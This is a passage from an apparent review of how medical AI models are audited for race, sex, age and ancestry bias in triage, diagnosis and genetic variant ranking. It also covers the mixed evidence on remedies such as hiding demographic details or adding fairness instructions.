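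The test also required the model to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this exam format contributed to the failures, because models behave differently when picking a letter than when writing freely. It cites work on open models in which features for medical concepts were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. This objection matters less for comparisons by race and sex, since the format was the same for every patient, but a forced choice can hide a change in the model's confidence.

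The table gives the results for race, sex and played-down symptoms. For the clear cases, it shows the share of urgent or emergency answers that were not urgent enough. For the borderline cases, it shows the share in which the recommended urgency shifted.

| Detail | Cases | Without it | With it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | Clear | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
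| Patient is a woman | Clear | 14.3% | 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Patient is Black | Borderline | 9.6% | 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Patient is a woman | Borderline | 7.5% | 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |
| Symptoms played down | Borderline | 3.3% | 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6) |

Neither race nor sex had a significant effect, as epocrates' summary for doctors, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), reports. But the intervals are very wide. The one for Black patients in clear cases runs from half to more than seven times the odds of being under-triaged.

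More answers from the same cases wouldn't have helped much, because a patient's race could have changed few of them. Of the 35 answers that weren't urgent enough, 33 were for asthma or ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of asthma for nearly everyone and almost never underrated that of the other illnesses. The test also never described a patient as White. It compared patients labelled Black with patients whose race wasn't given, whom the model could have treated as being of any race. The study therefore rules out an enormous effect of race, but it could have missed a smaller one that still matters.

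### Triage checked against what happened to patients

A paired test can show that an answer changed, but it usually can't show that the change would have hurt anyone. Philip Jarrett and colleagues addressed this by using real patients whose outcomes they knew. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. They took emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data, and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. They asked three open models which patient should be seen first. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the correct patient well over half the time.

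Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the model switch its choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

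This is better evidence of a null result for race than the ChatGPT Health study provides. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the details, models and hospitals, each combination had about 2,000 comparisons. Based on the worked example in the previous section, that is nearly enough to detect a net shift of 2 percentage points. But the result applies only to the three models tested, and to choosing between two patients rather than ranking a full waiting room.

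The frequent-visitor result could partly be noise, since any added sentence will change some answers, so the team compared stigmatising phrases with more neutral ones. The stigmatising version was more harmful in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases don't always mean the same thing. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is at risk of an overdose or a blood infection, which are reasons to see that patient sooner. If the second phrase moved the patient down the queue, the model did worse than it would have by ignoring the phrase.

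### Age

Most audits don't vary the patient's age. Omar and colleagues included an age in every case but didn't vary it, and Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't vary age either. A practical reason is that age changes the likelihood of so many diseases that a change in the model's answer is often correct, whereas clinicians can agree on plenty of cases in which race should make no difference.

The clearest evidence on age comes from *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, the study in which models diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). Every patient had a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. The patient was a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, and each model answered 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often the models sent younger patients to the emergency department.

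| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared at 65, so an audit would have missed it by testing only older patients, or by averaging results across all ages in a mostly older sample.

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is more common in women, but the models were wrong to base urgency on the most likely diagnosis. Doctors can diagnose IIH only after a scan has ruled out a tumour or a clot in the veins of the brain, and IIH can itself cause permanent loss of sight. To use invented numbers, if the probability of a tumour or clot were 5% in the woman and 15% in the man, and an urgent scan were worthwhile above 1%, both should go to the emergency department. The models rated the symptoms of both sexes as similarly severe (7 to 9 out of 10),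 which makes the difference in advice harder to defend.

All 630 answers in the study concern the same symptoms, so the study can't show how often this kind of mistake happens. It does show that fairly recent models can make a large one, and that age and sex need to be tested together.

There is little other evidence on age. In McCalla and colleagues' ambiguous cases, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 20% lower for adults than for adolescents, which is a sensible direction because anorexia usually begins in the teens or early twenties. The odds for young adults did not differ significantly from those for adolescents, and age made no significant difference to diagnoses of depression. Ahmed and Sadka also varied age in their exam-question audit of Mistral and found no significant difference in accuracy, but exam questions usually contain enough information to determine the answer. Jarrett's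 team added age and other details to real records, and more studies should do the same.

To test age properly, an auditor should use more than two ages. The auditor can give the model the same case at 25, 35 and so on up to 85, and compare its probabilities with published disease rates at each age. A good model's estimates for giant cell arteritis should be close to zero until about 50 and then climb. A sudden drop in the treatments offered after 75, when the diagnosis and general health are the same, would need a medical explanation.

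### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single explanation from the published results. The table shows two differences that are easy to overlook.

| Study | Clinical material | Check on chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, 2024 version | 500 cases | One answer per question and version |
| Xiao and colleagues | 801 exam questions | Temperature set to zero |
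| *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* | 50 cases | Ten runs, but no same-sex comparison |
| *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* | 19 cases | 25 runs of each version |
| McCalla and colleagues | One illness in three writing styles | A subset rerun at a slightly different temperature |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 cases | One answer per version |
| *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* | One set of symptoms | 30 runs of each version |

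**Clear and ambiguous cases.** The ambiguity of the case is the best-supported explanation. As Bayes' rule predicts, the eating-disorder study found large differences in ambiguous cases and none in clear ones. The ChatGPT Health study also supports it, since playing down the symptoms had a significant effect only in borderline cases. But ambiguity isn't enough by itself, because race had no detectable effect in those same cases. Clarity doesn't fully protect against such effects either, since provocative background text lowered the models' accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' test, where every question has one right answer.

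A model can therefore pass an audit made of textbook cases and still treat people differently at a first appointment, before test results are available. But a difference in an ambiguous case isn't necessarily a fault, because a justified prior should also have its largest effect in such cases.

**Diagnosis and treatment.** Evidence is mixed on whether models diagnose fairly but recommend treatment unfairly, as some researchers suspect. Omar and colleagues found the most bias in mental health recommendations, less in treatment and testing, and the least in urgency. The Chinese models changed their rankings of diagnoses but not their advice about scans. The pain-management audit found almost no differences in ratings or opioid decisions. In the headache study, the difference in treatment came directly from the diagnosis. In the most affected decisions, the case seems to have given the model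 little relevant information, as when it had to decide whether someone with a physical complaint needed a psychiatric assessment. If so, the differences between types of decision are largely another effect of ambiguity.

**Newer and older models.** There are only modest signs that newer models are less biased. Three models from 2026 produced the very large gaps in the headache study. Among McCalla and colleagues' ten models, the odds ratio for depression in Black patients was lowest in a small, cheap version of Llama (2.7) and highest in Mistral's large model (11.7), though these figures have the problems described above. The best test is to run the same cases on successive models from one company. On Xiao and colleagues' questions, the accuracy gap between men and women was 16.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.1 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 still had a gap of over 10 points between privileged and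 unprivileged patients. McCalla and colleagues also tested an older and a newer model from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the older one was the cheaper version each time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its capability. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so a hospital buying one of those can't rely on any of the results.

Results depend heavily on how a test conveys the patient's identity. Bare labels mostly had small effects on exam questions, and added background had large ones. Social details may matter more than race itself. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details in emergency cases, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form, and reports discrimination based on them. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that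 stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions. Both results fit Jarrett's finding that a label such as "frequent visitor" did more harm than a patient's race.

These details can also have effects that nobody intended. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* found that, in one model, adding that the patient was homeless raised the urgency in 15.6% of cases and lowered it in 2.6%. Adding that the patient had stable housing lowered the urgency in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%. Each phrase changed 18–19% of the answers, so the flip rate alone would not show that they mostly moved urgency in opposite directions. A tester who used "stable housing" as the neutral version would wrongly attribute the whole difference to homelessness.

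If doctors write stigmatising phrases more often about Black patients, a model whose output is affected by those phrases will put Black patients at a disadvantage, even if race itself has no effect on the output. A paired test that changes only the word "Black" would not detect this.

**Missing rerun checks.** Chance variation probably explains much of the 58–78% in the sex-bias study, but it can't explain all the positive results. The Chinese models answered each version 25 times, and the headache study's gaps of up to 90 percentage points are far too large to be noise. McCalla and colleagues reran 192 of their cases with eight of the models at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.1, and 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Even if all the changes were in the ambiguous half of the cases, only about 5% of the diagnoses in that half would have changed, much less than the differences between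 racial groups. Randomness therefore doesn't explain their result, though another cause, such as uneven wording, might.

Reporting flip rates without a floor also makes studies look more contradictory than they are. When Young and Matthews changed the patient's sex in emergency cases, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate was about three times the net shift against women. One researcher could report that flip rate as serious bias, while another with a smaller sample could look at the same model's net shift and report no significant difference.

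## Testing models that rank genes and variants

In the diagnosis and triage studies, the model received little more than a patient's story. In rare-disease genetics, it also receives a list of candidate genes chosen by other software. The patient's age, sex or ancestry can affect that list before it reaches the language model, so an auditor has to test the whole pipeline as well as the prompt.

A team at the University of Tübingen in Germany built aiDIVA to find the variant causing a patient's disease. It is a good system to work through because *aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in enough detail to show where demographics enter the process.

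### Where demographics enter the pipeline

aiDIVA first ranks the patient's variants in three ways. One ranking uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate how harmful each variant is. The software then combines that estimate with how well the gene fits the patient's symptoms. The other two rankings, for dominant and recessive disease, use a points system based on published evidence. GPT-4o receives the top ten candidates from each ranking and picks three. A second random forest merges everything into a final list.

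| Step | Demographic fact involved | What aiDIVA does |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency filter | Ancestry | Discards variants with an allele frequency above 1% in gnomAD |
| Points for rarity | Ancestry | Adds points if gnomAD or the hospital's own database has few or no carriers |
| Points for inheritance | Sex | Adds points if the gene's known pattern of inheritance fits, including on the X chromosome |
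| Symptom matching | Age | Compares the patient's symptoms with those listed for each gene |
| Prompt to GPT-4o | Age and sex | States both, along with symptoms and candidate genes, but not ancestry |

In the dominant ranking, a harmless variant from a poorly sampled population can gain as many points from missing data as from a matching symptom. A variant gets 1 point if gnomAD doesn't contain it and another if it has appeared fewer than three times in the hospital's database. A gene that matches one of the patient's symptoms gets 2 points (the formula is 1 plus the square root of the number of matches). The *CHAMP1* variant described earlier would have gained the first point from a version of gnomAD that lacked it, and probably the second at a hospital with few East African patients. If the filter had used the correct frequency of 2.2%, it would have discarded the variant.

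The random forest has the same weakness, since it sets the frequency to zero for any variant missing from gnomAD, and frequency is one of its most influential inputs. GPT-4o then receives neither the frequencies nor the patient's ancestry, so nothing in its prompt would show that a gene made the top ten only because gnomAD included too few people of that ancestry.

Sex matters most for genes on the X chromosome. Most men have one X, so a single altered copy of a gene can make a boy ill while his sister, who also has a working copy, stays well. aiDIVA's recessive ranking gives a point for two altered copies. A boy usually has only one copy of an X-linked gene, so he gets the point only if the software records his variant as "homozygous", the usual term for a variant on both copies, as some genetics software does. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system that uses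 Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt includes a note that "homozygous" may mean a single X copy if the patient is male, but it has no field for the patient's sex.

aiDIVA's prompt includes the patient's age at diagnosis, which may come decades after the first symptoms. A 40-year-old who has had seizures since infancy could look like someone with an adult-onset disease. Age at onset would usually be more informative, but the hospital may not have recorded it.

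### What GPT-4o added to aiDIVA

Boceck and colleagues tested aiDIVA on 3,041 patients whose causal variants experts had already found. They trained the final ranking on two-thirds of these cases. In the remaining third, aiDIVA ranked the causal variant in the top three 97.4% of the time. It did so 93.3% of the time in 1,014 patients diagnosed later, whose variants weren't in the main disease databases when the models were trained.

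These results are for the whole system. To see what the language model contributed, the researchers took the 2,890 cases in which the first random forest had ranked the causal variant in its top ten. They called a case easy if the variant was in the top three and difficult if it was fourth to tenth. The table shows the results with the first version of the prompt.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
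|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 2,528 | 362 |
| Causal gene in top three before GPT-4o | 2,528 | 0 |
| Causal gene in top three after GPT-4o | 2,335 | 299 |

GPT-4o rescued 83% of the difficult cases and lost 8% of the easy ones. Some movement in both directions was inevitable, because by definition the difficult cases could only improve and the easy ones could only get worse. But picking three of the ten genes at random would have rescued only 30% of the difficult cases, so GPT-4o clearly did better than chance on them. The net gain was 106 cases, or about 4% of the total, which is much smaller than the rescue rate suggests because there were seven times as many easy cases as difficult ones.

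The researchers tried to recover the 193 lost cases by giving GPT-4o more information. Adding a rough rating of how much each variant disrupts its protein brought 79 back into the top three, and also adding whether both copies of the gene were altered raised that to 88. Resending the original prompt had recovered 53, so the extra information accounts for about 35 of the 88 recoveries.

In the rerun, 53 wrong answers became right, but only one right answer became wrong. If the researchers reran all the easy cases and the answers varied only by chance, the two numbers should have been about equal. Something else probably changed between the runs. For instance, each request to GPT-4o contained five patients, so rerunning selected cases may have grouped the patients differently. An auditor can avoid this problem by including only one patient in each request.

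In a separate check, Boceck and colleagues sent the prompts for 200 randomly chosen cases five times each.

| Correct gene in the top three | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| In all five runs | 87% | 82% |
| In some runs | 6% | 5% |
| In none | 7% | 13% |

When a case gave mixed results, 40% to 60% of the pairs among its five runs disagreed, so the rerun floor for the top three is fairly low, at about 2% to 4%. But GPT-4o failed all five runs in more cases than it gave mixed results, and rerunning it won't fix those consistent failures.

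Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their system takes the top 100 genes from a conventional ranking tool, has Claude rerank them ten times, and combines the ten lists by voting. Across 356 diagnosed patients, the system ranked the correct gene first about 78% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% when Claude worked without the conventional tool. But it demoted the correct gene in 20 of the 229 cases where the conventional tool had ranked it first.

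We can't tell from these figures whether the systems work equally well for everyone. The Tübingen data included each patient's age and sex but not ancestry. The test also excluded patients without a firm diagnosis, and only 4,186 of the hospital's 21,763 patients had one. Those excluded included anyone whose variant was still of uncertain significance, a result that is more common in poorly sampled ancestry groups. The patients from those groups who were tested were therefore probably easier to diagnose than those who were left out.

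Another weakness of the prompt affects undiagnosed patients. GPT-4o has to say which of the ten genes best explains the symptoms, and it may give a confident top three even if none of the ten explains them. Boceck and colleagues report that its answers were unreliable for cases that experts couldn't solve.

### The preference for well-studied genes

Earlier studies had found two tendencies in the models that could affect some patients more than others. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave five models from 2023 the symptoms of 276 diagnosed patients and asked for likely genes, without supplying candidates. GPT-4 did best, but only 17% of its lists of 50 genes included the right one.

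The models often named well-known genes. GPT-4 named *FOXG1*, which is linked to a severe childhood brain disorder, in at least 2,791 answers, although that gene didn't cause any patient's disease. Even with the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 genes that did cause a patient's disease. The genes it missed tended to have few publications. Google Scholar returned about 1,000 results each for *DHX30* and *WDR26*, against 471,000 for the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*. The number of publications doesn't fully explain the results, since some models did well on *CDKL5*, which had 8,350 results, while GPT-4 never named *TAF1*, which had 9,950.

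In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave the models an easier task by supplying the candidate genes. For each of 1,353 patients, they mixed the causal gene with randomly chosen genes in which the patient also had variants, making lists of up to 50. In the cohort where GPT-4 did best, it ranked the causal gene first about 40% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess. The models still tended to rank genes higher if they had more entries in ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories have classified.

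Some of this preference is justified. A gene has many ClinVar entries partly because laboratories often find disease-causing variants in it, so the number of entries is a crude base rate. The preference becomes an error when it outweighs the patient's symptoms, as it presumably did in many of the *FOXG1* answers.

Neeley and colleagues also found that genes near the end of the prompt got worse ranks on average, which has no medical justification. This order effect could reinforce mistakes made earlier in a pipeline. If the earlier software lists its candidates from best to worst, a harmless variant that got extra points for missing data will be near the top, where the model is more likely to rank it highly.

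They tried to correct both problems by splitting the candidates into random groups of five, asking GPT-3.5 for each gene's probability of being the cause, and repeating this with new groups. A gene's final score is its average over *N* rounds:

*S*(*g*) = (1/*N*) × [*P*₁(*g*) + *P*₂(*g*) + … + *P*ₙ(*g*)]

Accuracy rose in all three groups of patients, and most for the longer lists. Shuffling should largely cancel the effect of order, because each gene appears in every position. It probably does less to reduce the preference for famous genes, because it gives the model no new information about obscure ones. Lee and colleagues' voting method reduces random variation by repeating a prompt ten times, but if the genes are in the same order each time, every vote will have the same order bias.

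GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and even aiDIVA used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. These numbers are a good reason to test a current model, but they can't be used to estimate how badly it will do.

### How this could become an ancestry bias

None of these studies compared patients by ancestry, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a model puts the causal gene in its top three for 90% of patients whose disease gene is well studied and 70% of patients whose gene isn't. If 10% of one ancestry group and 30% of another have a disease caused by a little-studied gene, the success rates will be:

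- first group: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%
- second group: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

The second group does worse even though the model is never given anyone's ancestry. Removing ancestry from the prompt wouldn't help, and a paired test that changed only the stated ancestry wouldn't detect the gap.

The size of any real gap is hard to estimate. Most rare-disease genes have the same function in everyone, so a gene that researchers first linked to a disease in Europeans can still be the cause of a Kenyan patient's disease. The bias would mostly affect people with diseases that are rare outside one little-studied population and people whose symptoms differ from the published descriptions.

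The closest study to a direct test comes from Saudi Arabia. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, asked GPT-4 to pick a causal gene from among 24 random ones. It ranked the right gene first in 85% of 100 cases from ClinVar and 78% of 500 cases from a database of Saudi patients. Exomiser, a widely used conventional tool, dropped further, from 84% to 66%.

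Differences in the symptom data are a simpler explanation for this gap than ancestry. The ClinVar cases used textbook lists of symptoms for each disease, while the Saudi cases used the symptoms doctors had recorded in actual patients, which are messier. A fair comparison would need equally messy records from patients of different ancestries.

### Children, adults and 282 genetic conditions

Much of what doctors know about genetic disease comes from children. Othman, Flaharty and colleagues give several reasons in *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* (2025). Most clinical geneticists also trained in paediatrics, so they see and write about children. Until recent decades, many children with severe conditions didn't live to adulthood. In some places, insurers are less willing to pay for an adult's genetic test.

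This matters for adults because a disease can look different later in life. In systemic primary carnitine deficiency, in which the body can't use fat properly for energy, children tend to become lethargic with low blood sugar after fasting. Adults are more likely to have an irregular heartbeat or to die suddenly. A model that learned only the childhood symptoms might rank the gene far too low for a 45-year-old with heart trouble. The same would apply to any software that matches symptoms against a list drawn from published cases.

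Othman and colleagues mostly did not find this bias, although they had expected to. They asked Llama-2-70b and GPT-3.5 to write one vignette about a child and one about an adult for each of 282 genetic conditions. Llama wrote a second set after the researchers gave it reference material, and clinicians graded all 1,692 vignettes. For the 236 conditions that occur in both children and adults, the child and adult vignettes did not differ significantly in quality.

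The models made mistakes with conditions limited to one age group. They described adults in their thirties with diseases that usually kill in childhood or go away before adulthood, and a 10-year-old with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a nerve disease of adults. But the researchers had asked for a child and an adult in every case, so the models could have avoided these mistakes only by refusing. GPT-3.5 occasionally objected.

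Surprisingly, Llama wrote about 7.3 boys for every girl, and GPT-3.5 about 4.4. For adults, GPT-3.5 wrote 2.7 men for every woman. Leaving out conditions that mostly affect one sex didn't change these ratios much. The ratios are a good reason to test whether either model would miss a disease in a girl, though, as with the invented patients in general medicine, they don't show that it would.

The result on age is only partly reassuring, because describing a patient with a named disease is much easier than recognising the disease from the patient's symptoms, and ranking genes requires the second skill. GPT-3.5 also did worse for adults in a small follow-up on treatment plans for ten conditions that Llama had handled badly. Its plans were fully accurate for seven of the ten children but only four of the ten adults, a difference that could easily be chance with so few cases.

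### The reranking test

Kafkas and colleagues came closest to testing how demographic facts affect gene ranking, while choosing a prompt. With GPT-3.5 and ten candidate genes, adding the patient's sex and the suspected pattern of inheritance raised the share of correct first choices from 74% to 76%. That is one extra case out of 50, and they added both facts together, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of sex. Replacing gene symbols with full names cut the share from 76% to 30%, so a prompt's wording can affect accuracy far more than adding these two facts did.

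A limited search of PubMed and preprints found no study of gene ranking that varied only the patient's stated ancestry. A hospital or research group with enough solved cases could run one as follows:

1. Choose cases that experts solved after the model's training data ended, and keep the same candidate genes for each patient throughout.
2. Write a full prompt that states the patient's true age, sex and ancestry. Then write six more versions, each with one of the three facts removed or swapped. (For aiDIVA, the version without ancestry is the normal prompt.)
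3. Send each patient in a separate request, and try several orders of the genes, using the same orders for every version.
4. Rerun the full prompt to measure the rerun floor, and add a paraphrased version to measure the effect of wording.
5. Record the rank of the causal gene in each answer. If the model leaves it out, count it as last.
6. For each change, count how many causal genes enter the top three and how many leave it, and apply McNemar's test to the two counts.

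Models omit candidates often enough that tests need a rule for handling omissions. In Kafkas and colleagues' tests, 14% to 42% of GPT-4's lists were missing at least one candidate, depending on the prompt and dataset.

Some changes *should* move the causal gene, so clinicians need to write down the expected results first.

| Change to the prompt | Expected effect on the causal gene |
|---|---|
| Sex swapped, gene not on the X chromosome | None, unless the symptoms depend on sex |
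| Boy becomes girl, one altered copy of a recessive X-linked gene | Lower rank |
| Toddler becomes 60-year-old, disease fatal in early childhood | Lower rank |
| Age swapped, disease can begin at any age | Little or none |
| Ancestry removed or swapped, frequencies already matched to the patient's group | Little or none |

X-linked cases need separate analysis. If the prompt calls a boy's single altered copy "homozygous", changing only his sex creates a girl with two altered copies, and the gene should then stay near the top, so the tester has to correct that label too. For ancestry, if the software has already used group-specific frequencies to choose the candidates, a model that moves a gene far up or down the ranking because of the stated ancestry may be counting the same information twice.

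If changing a demographic detail moves the causal gene into or out of the top three for 6% of patients, the test needs about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 2 percentage points. Few hospitals have that many solved cases from one small ancestry group, so most would have to pool cases with other hospitals.

A public collection of 5,213 published case reports is large enough to start with. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) turned these reports into prompts with a fixed template, which states the patient's sex, age at onset and age at last examination before listing the symptoms. They asked seven models for a diagnosis without giving them any genes. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser did so in 35.5%,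 using only the symptoms and not the patient's age or sex.

Removing or swapping age and sex in these prompts would be simple. The case files contain the causal variants, so a tester could add lists of candidate genes. Ancestry would be harder to vary because the template doesn't include it, so the tester would have to find it in the original reports. The cases cover only 378 diseases, with about 14 patients each, so the analysis should treat patients with the same disease gene as a cluster. Because the reports are public, a newer model may have learned some of the answers in training.

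Because the reranking test keeps the candidate genes fixed, it can't detect errors in choosing them or the effect of having little published research on a group's disease genes. To find these problems, the auditor has to run the whole pipeline on solved cases from each ancestry group, leaving the patients' details unchanged. The useful measures are how often the causal gene misses the top ten, how many false candidates rank above it, and whether its rank depends on how much has been published about it. Rerunning the pipeline with variant frequencies matched to each patient's ancestry, as Tallman and colleagues did, would show how much of any gap between groups comes from the reference database.

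## Choosing and checking a way to reduce bias

When an audit finds that a patient's race or sex changes answers it shouldn't, the remedies range from altering what the model reads, which is cheapest, to retraining the model or collecting better data, which is most expensive. The evidence for all of them is limited. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, of which seven tried to reduce bias and six reported success. None of the six involved diagnosing patients; they covered such things as the variety of patients in invented teaching cases, the prediction of emotions, and legal text. The seventh, which covered advice on urgent care, found a possible age bias instead of reducing one. The review also warns that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

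### Hiding the patient's demographics

Software can delete a patient's name, age, sex and race before the case reaches the model. Deleting these details is harmless if they are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but if they are informative, patients who differ only in those details all get the same average estimate.

About nine in ten people with lupus are women. Suppose that 0.18% of women and 0.02% of men have it, and that a patient's rash, joint pain and tiredness have a combined likelihood ratio of 100 (invented figures). The chance of lupus is then 15% for a woman and 2% for a man, but a model without the patient's sex as an input will put both at about 9%. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men have these findings, and a specialist blood test is worthwhile above 10%, a model that uses sex will recommend the test for all the women, who include 153 of the 173 people with lupus. The model without sex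 will recommend it for nobody. Lowering that model's cut-off to 5% would reach everyone with lupus, but would also mean testing 1,000 men to find 20 cases. Ancestry can matter in the same way in genetics, where removing it from the frequency filter would bring back the false leads that ancestry-matched frequencies remove.

How urgently someone needs care should depend less on sex. Young and Matthews tested emergency triage in *EQUITRIAGE*, comparing an ordinary prompt with three possible remedies. One hid the patient's name, age and sex and changed pronouns to "they". The table shows the flip rate when the patient's sex was swapped, with the net shift in percentage points in brackets. The shifts are calculated from the published ratios, and a positive number means the model rated women as less urgent more often than it did men.

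| Model | Ordinary prompt | Details hidden | Told to ignore them | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% (+1.7) | 0.5% (0.0) | 11.7% (+0.6) | 11.6% (0.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (+4.4) | 11.9% (0.0) | 11.3% (+4.1) | 57.5% (+8.6) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% (+0.5) | 4.8% (0.0) | 38.1% (−4.2) | 46.9% (−3.5) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% (−0.5) | 13.5% (−0.5) | 34.3% (+0.8) | 46.9% (+0.9) |
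| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% (−1.8) | 63.5% (−0.3) | 48.9% (−1.0) | 63.9% (−3.4) |

Young and Matthews conclude that hiding the details worked well for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano but left the flip rate unchanged or higher in the other three models. A simpler reading is that the flip rates in that column show only how often each model changes its answer when the same prompt is rerun, because the male and female versions should be identical once the name, age, sex and pronouns are removed. DeepSeek's flip rate barely changed, probably because most of its flips were already noise, but its lean against women disappeared.

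A paired test can't show whether hiding patients' demographic details has reduced bias, because the two versions of each record become identical. Any model will then pass, even if it treats real men and women differently because of clues elsewhere in their notes. Removing every mention of race from nursing notes, for example, still left enough clues for simple models to tell Black and White patients apart. To find out whether hiding the details has worked, an auditor needs to compare the model's errors across real groups of patients.

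Hiding the details also made the models agree less with the triage nurses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini fell from 0.60 to 0.58, DeepSeek from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of this loss probably comes from hiding age, which affects how urgent a case is. Young and Matthews also tried keeping age and removing only name and sex. DeepSeek's answers were still skewed, so they concluded that age accounts for part of its bias. But they compared those answers with the ones for the original, unblinded cases. Two blinded versions of the same patient would have had the same age and findings, so age couldn't explain a difference between them.

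An earlier method hid the details only for a first opinion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Clinical Doctors?*, used 336,920 records from a Chinese hospital and asked GPT-4, ChatGPT and Qwen1.5-72B to choose among 193 diseases. Their method works as follows:

1. Hide the patient's sex and ask for a diagnosis, then do the same for age.
2. Feed those diagnoses back to the model for a second round.
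3. Separately, ask whether the diagnosis is more serious than the evidence supports, and whether the model has merely copied a disease named in the record.
4. Ask the model to choose among the resulting candidates.

Zhao and colleagues measured bias by comparing how many cases of a disease the model predicted, *p*, with how many there were, *a*:

*T* = 2σ(*p*/*a* − *a*/*p*) − 1

bias score = |*T*(men) − *T*(women)| / 2

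The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, so *T* is 0 when the counts match, positive when the model predicts too many cases and negative when it predicts too few. The records contained 600 heart attacks in men and 600 in women, but the model predicted 680 in men and 340 in women. That makes *T* 0.12 for men and −0.54 for women, and the bias score 0.33.

With the new method, the average sex score fell from 0.140 to 0.079 for GPT-4, from 0.125 to 0.100 for ChatGPT and from 0.092 to 0.057 for Qwen. Age scores fell by 20% to 23%. Accuracy also improved, and GPT-4's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 46.5 to 55.8 out of 100. This is the most encouraging result for any form of hiding, because it comes from real records and includes diseases for which age and sex are informative. But the method combined hiding with two other checks and several extra rounds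 of reasoning, and the reported results don't separate their effects. The score also compares total numbers of predicted and actual cases, not individual patients' diagnoses. GPT-4 predicted knee cartilage injuries in 460 women, fairly close to the true total of 600, but only 140 of those 460 women had one.

### Telling the model to be fair

Young and Matthews gave the models a one-sentence instruction to judge only clinical severity and not let demographics influence them. This lowered Gemini's bias against women from 1.7 to 0.6 points without reducing its agreement with the nurses. DeepSeek, which had the largest bias, hardly changed. GPT-4.1 Nano had shown almost no bias before the instruction, but afterward it had a bias of 4.2 points against men.

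The flip rates of GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral also roughly tripled or quadrupled. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to the patient's sex. It may instead have made their answers less stable in general. Only a rerun with the same instruction could distinguish between these explanations.

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) found similarly mixed results in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*. They varied the sex and ethnicity of patients in clinical challenges from the medical journal *JAMA* to build a set of cases called Counterfactual Patient Variations. A fairness instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, so the gap between them hardly changed. A separate measure of ethnic bias improved, moving from −0.68 to nearly zero (0.06). Llama 3's accuracy fell by 2.1 points for women and 0.5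 for men. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy changed by less than half a point either way.

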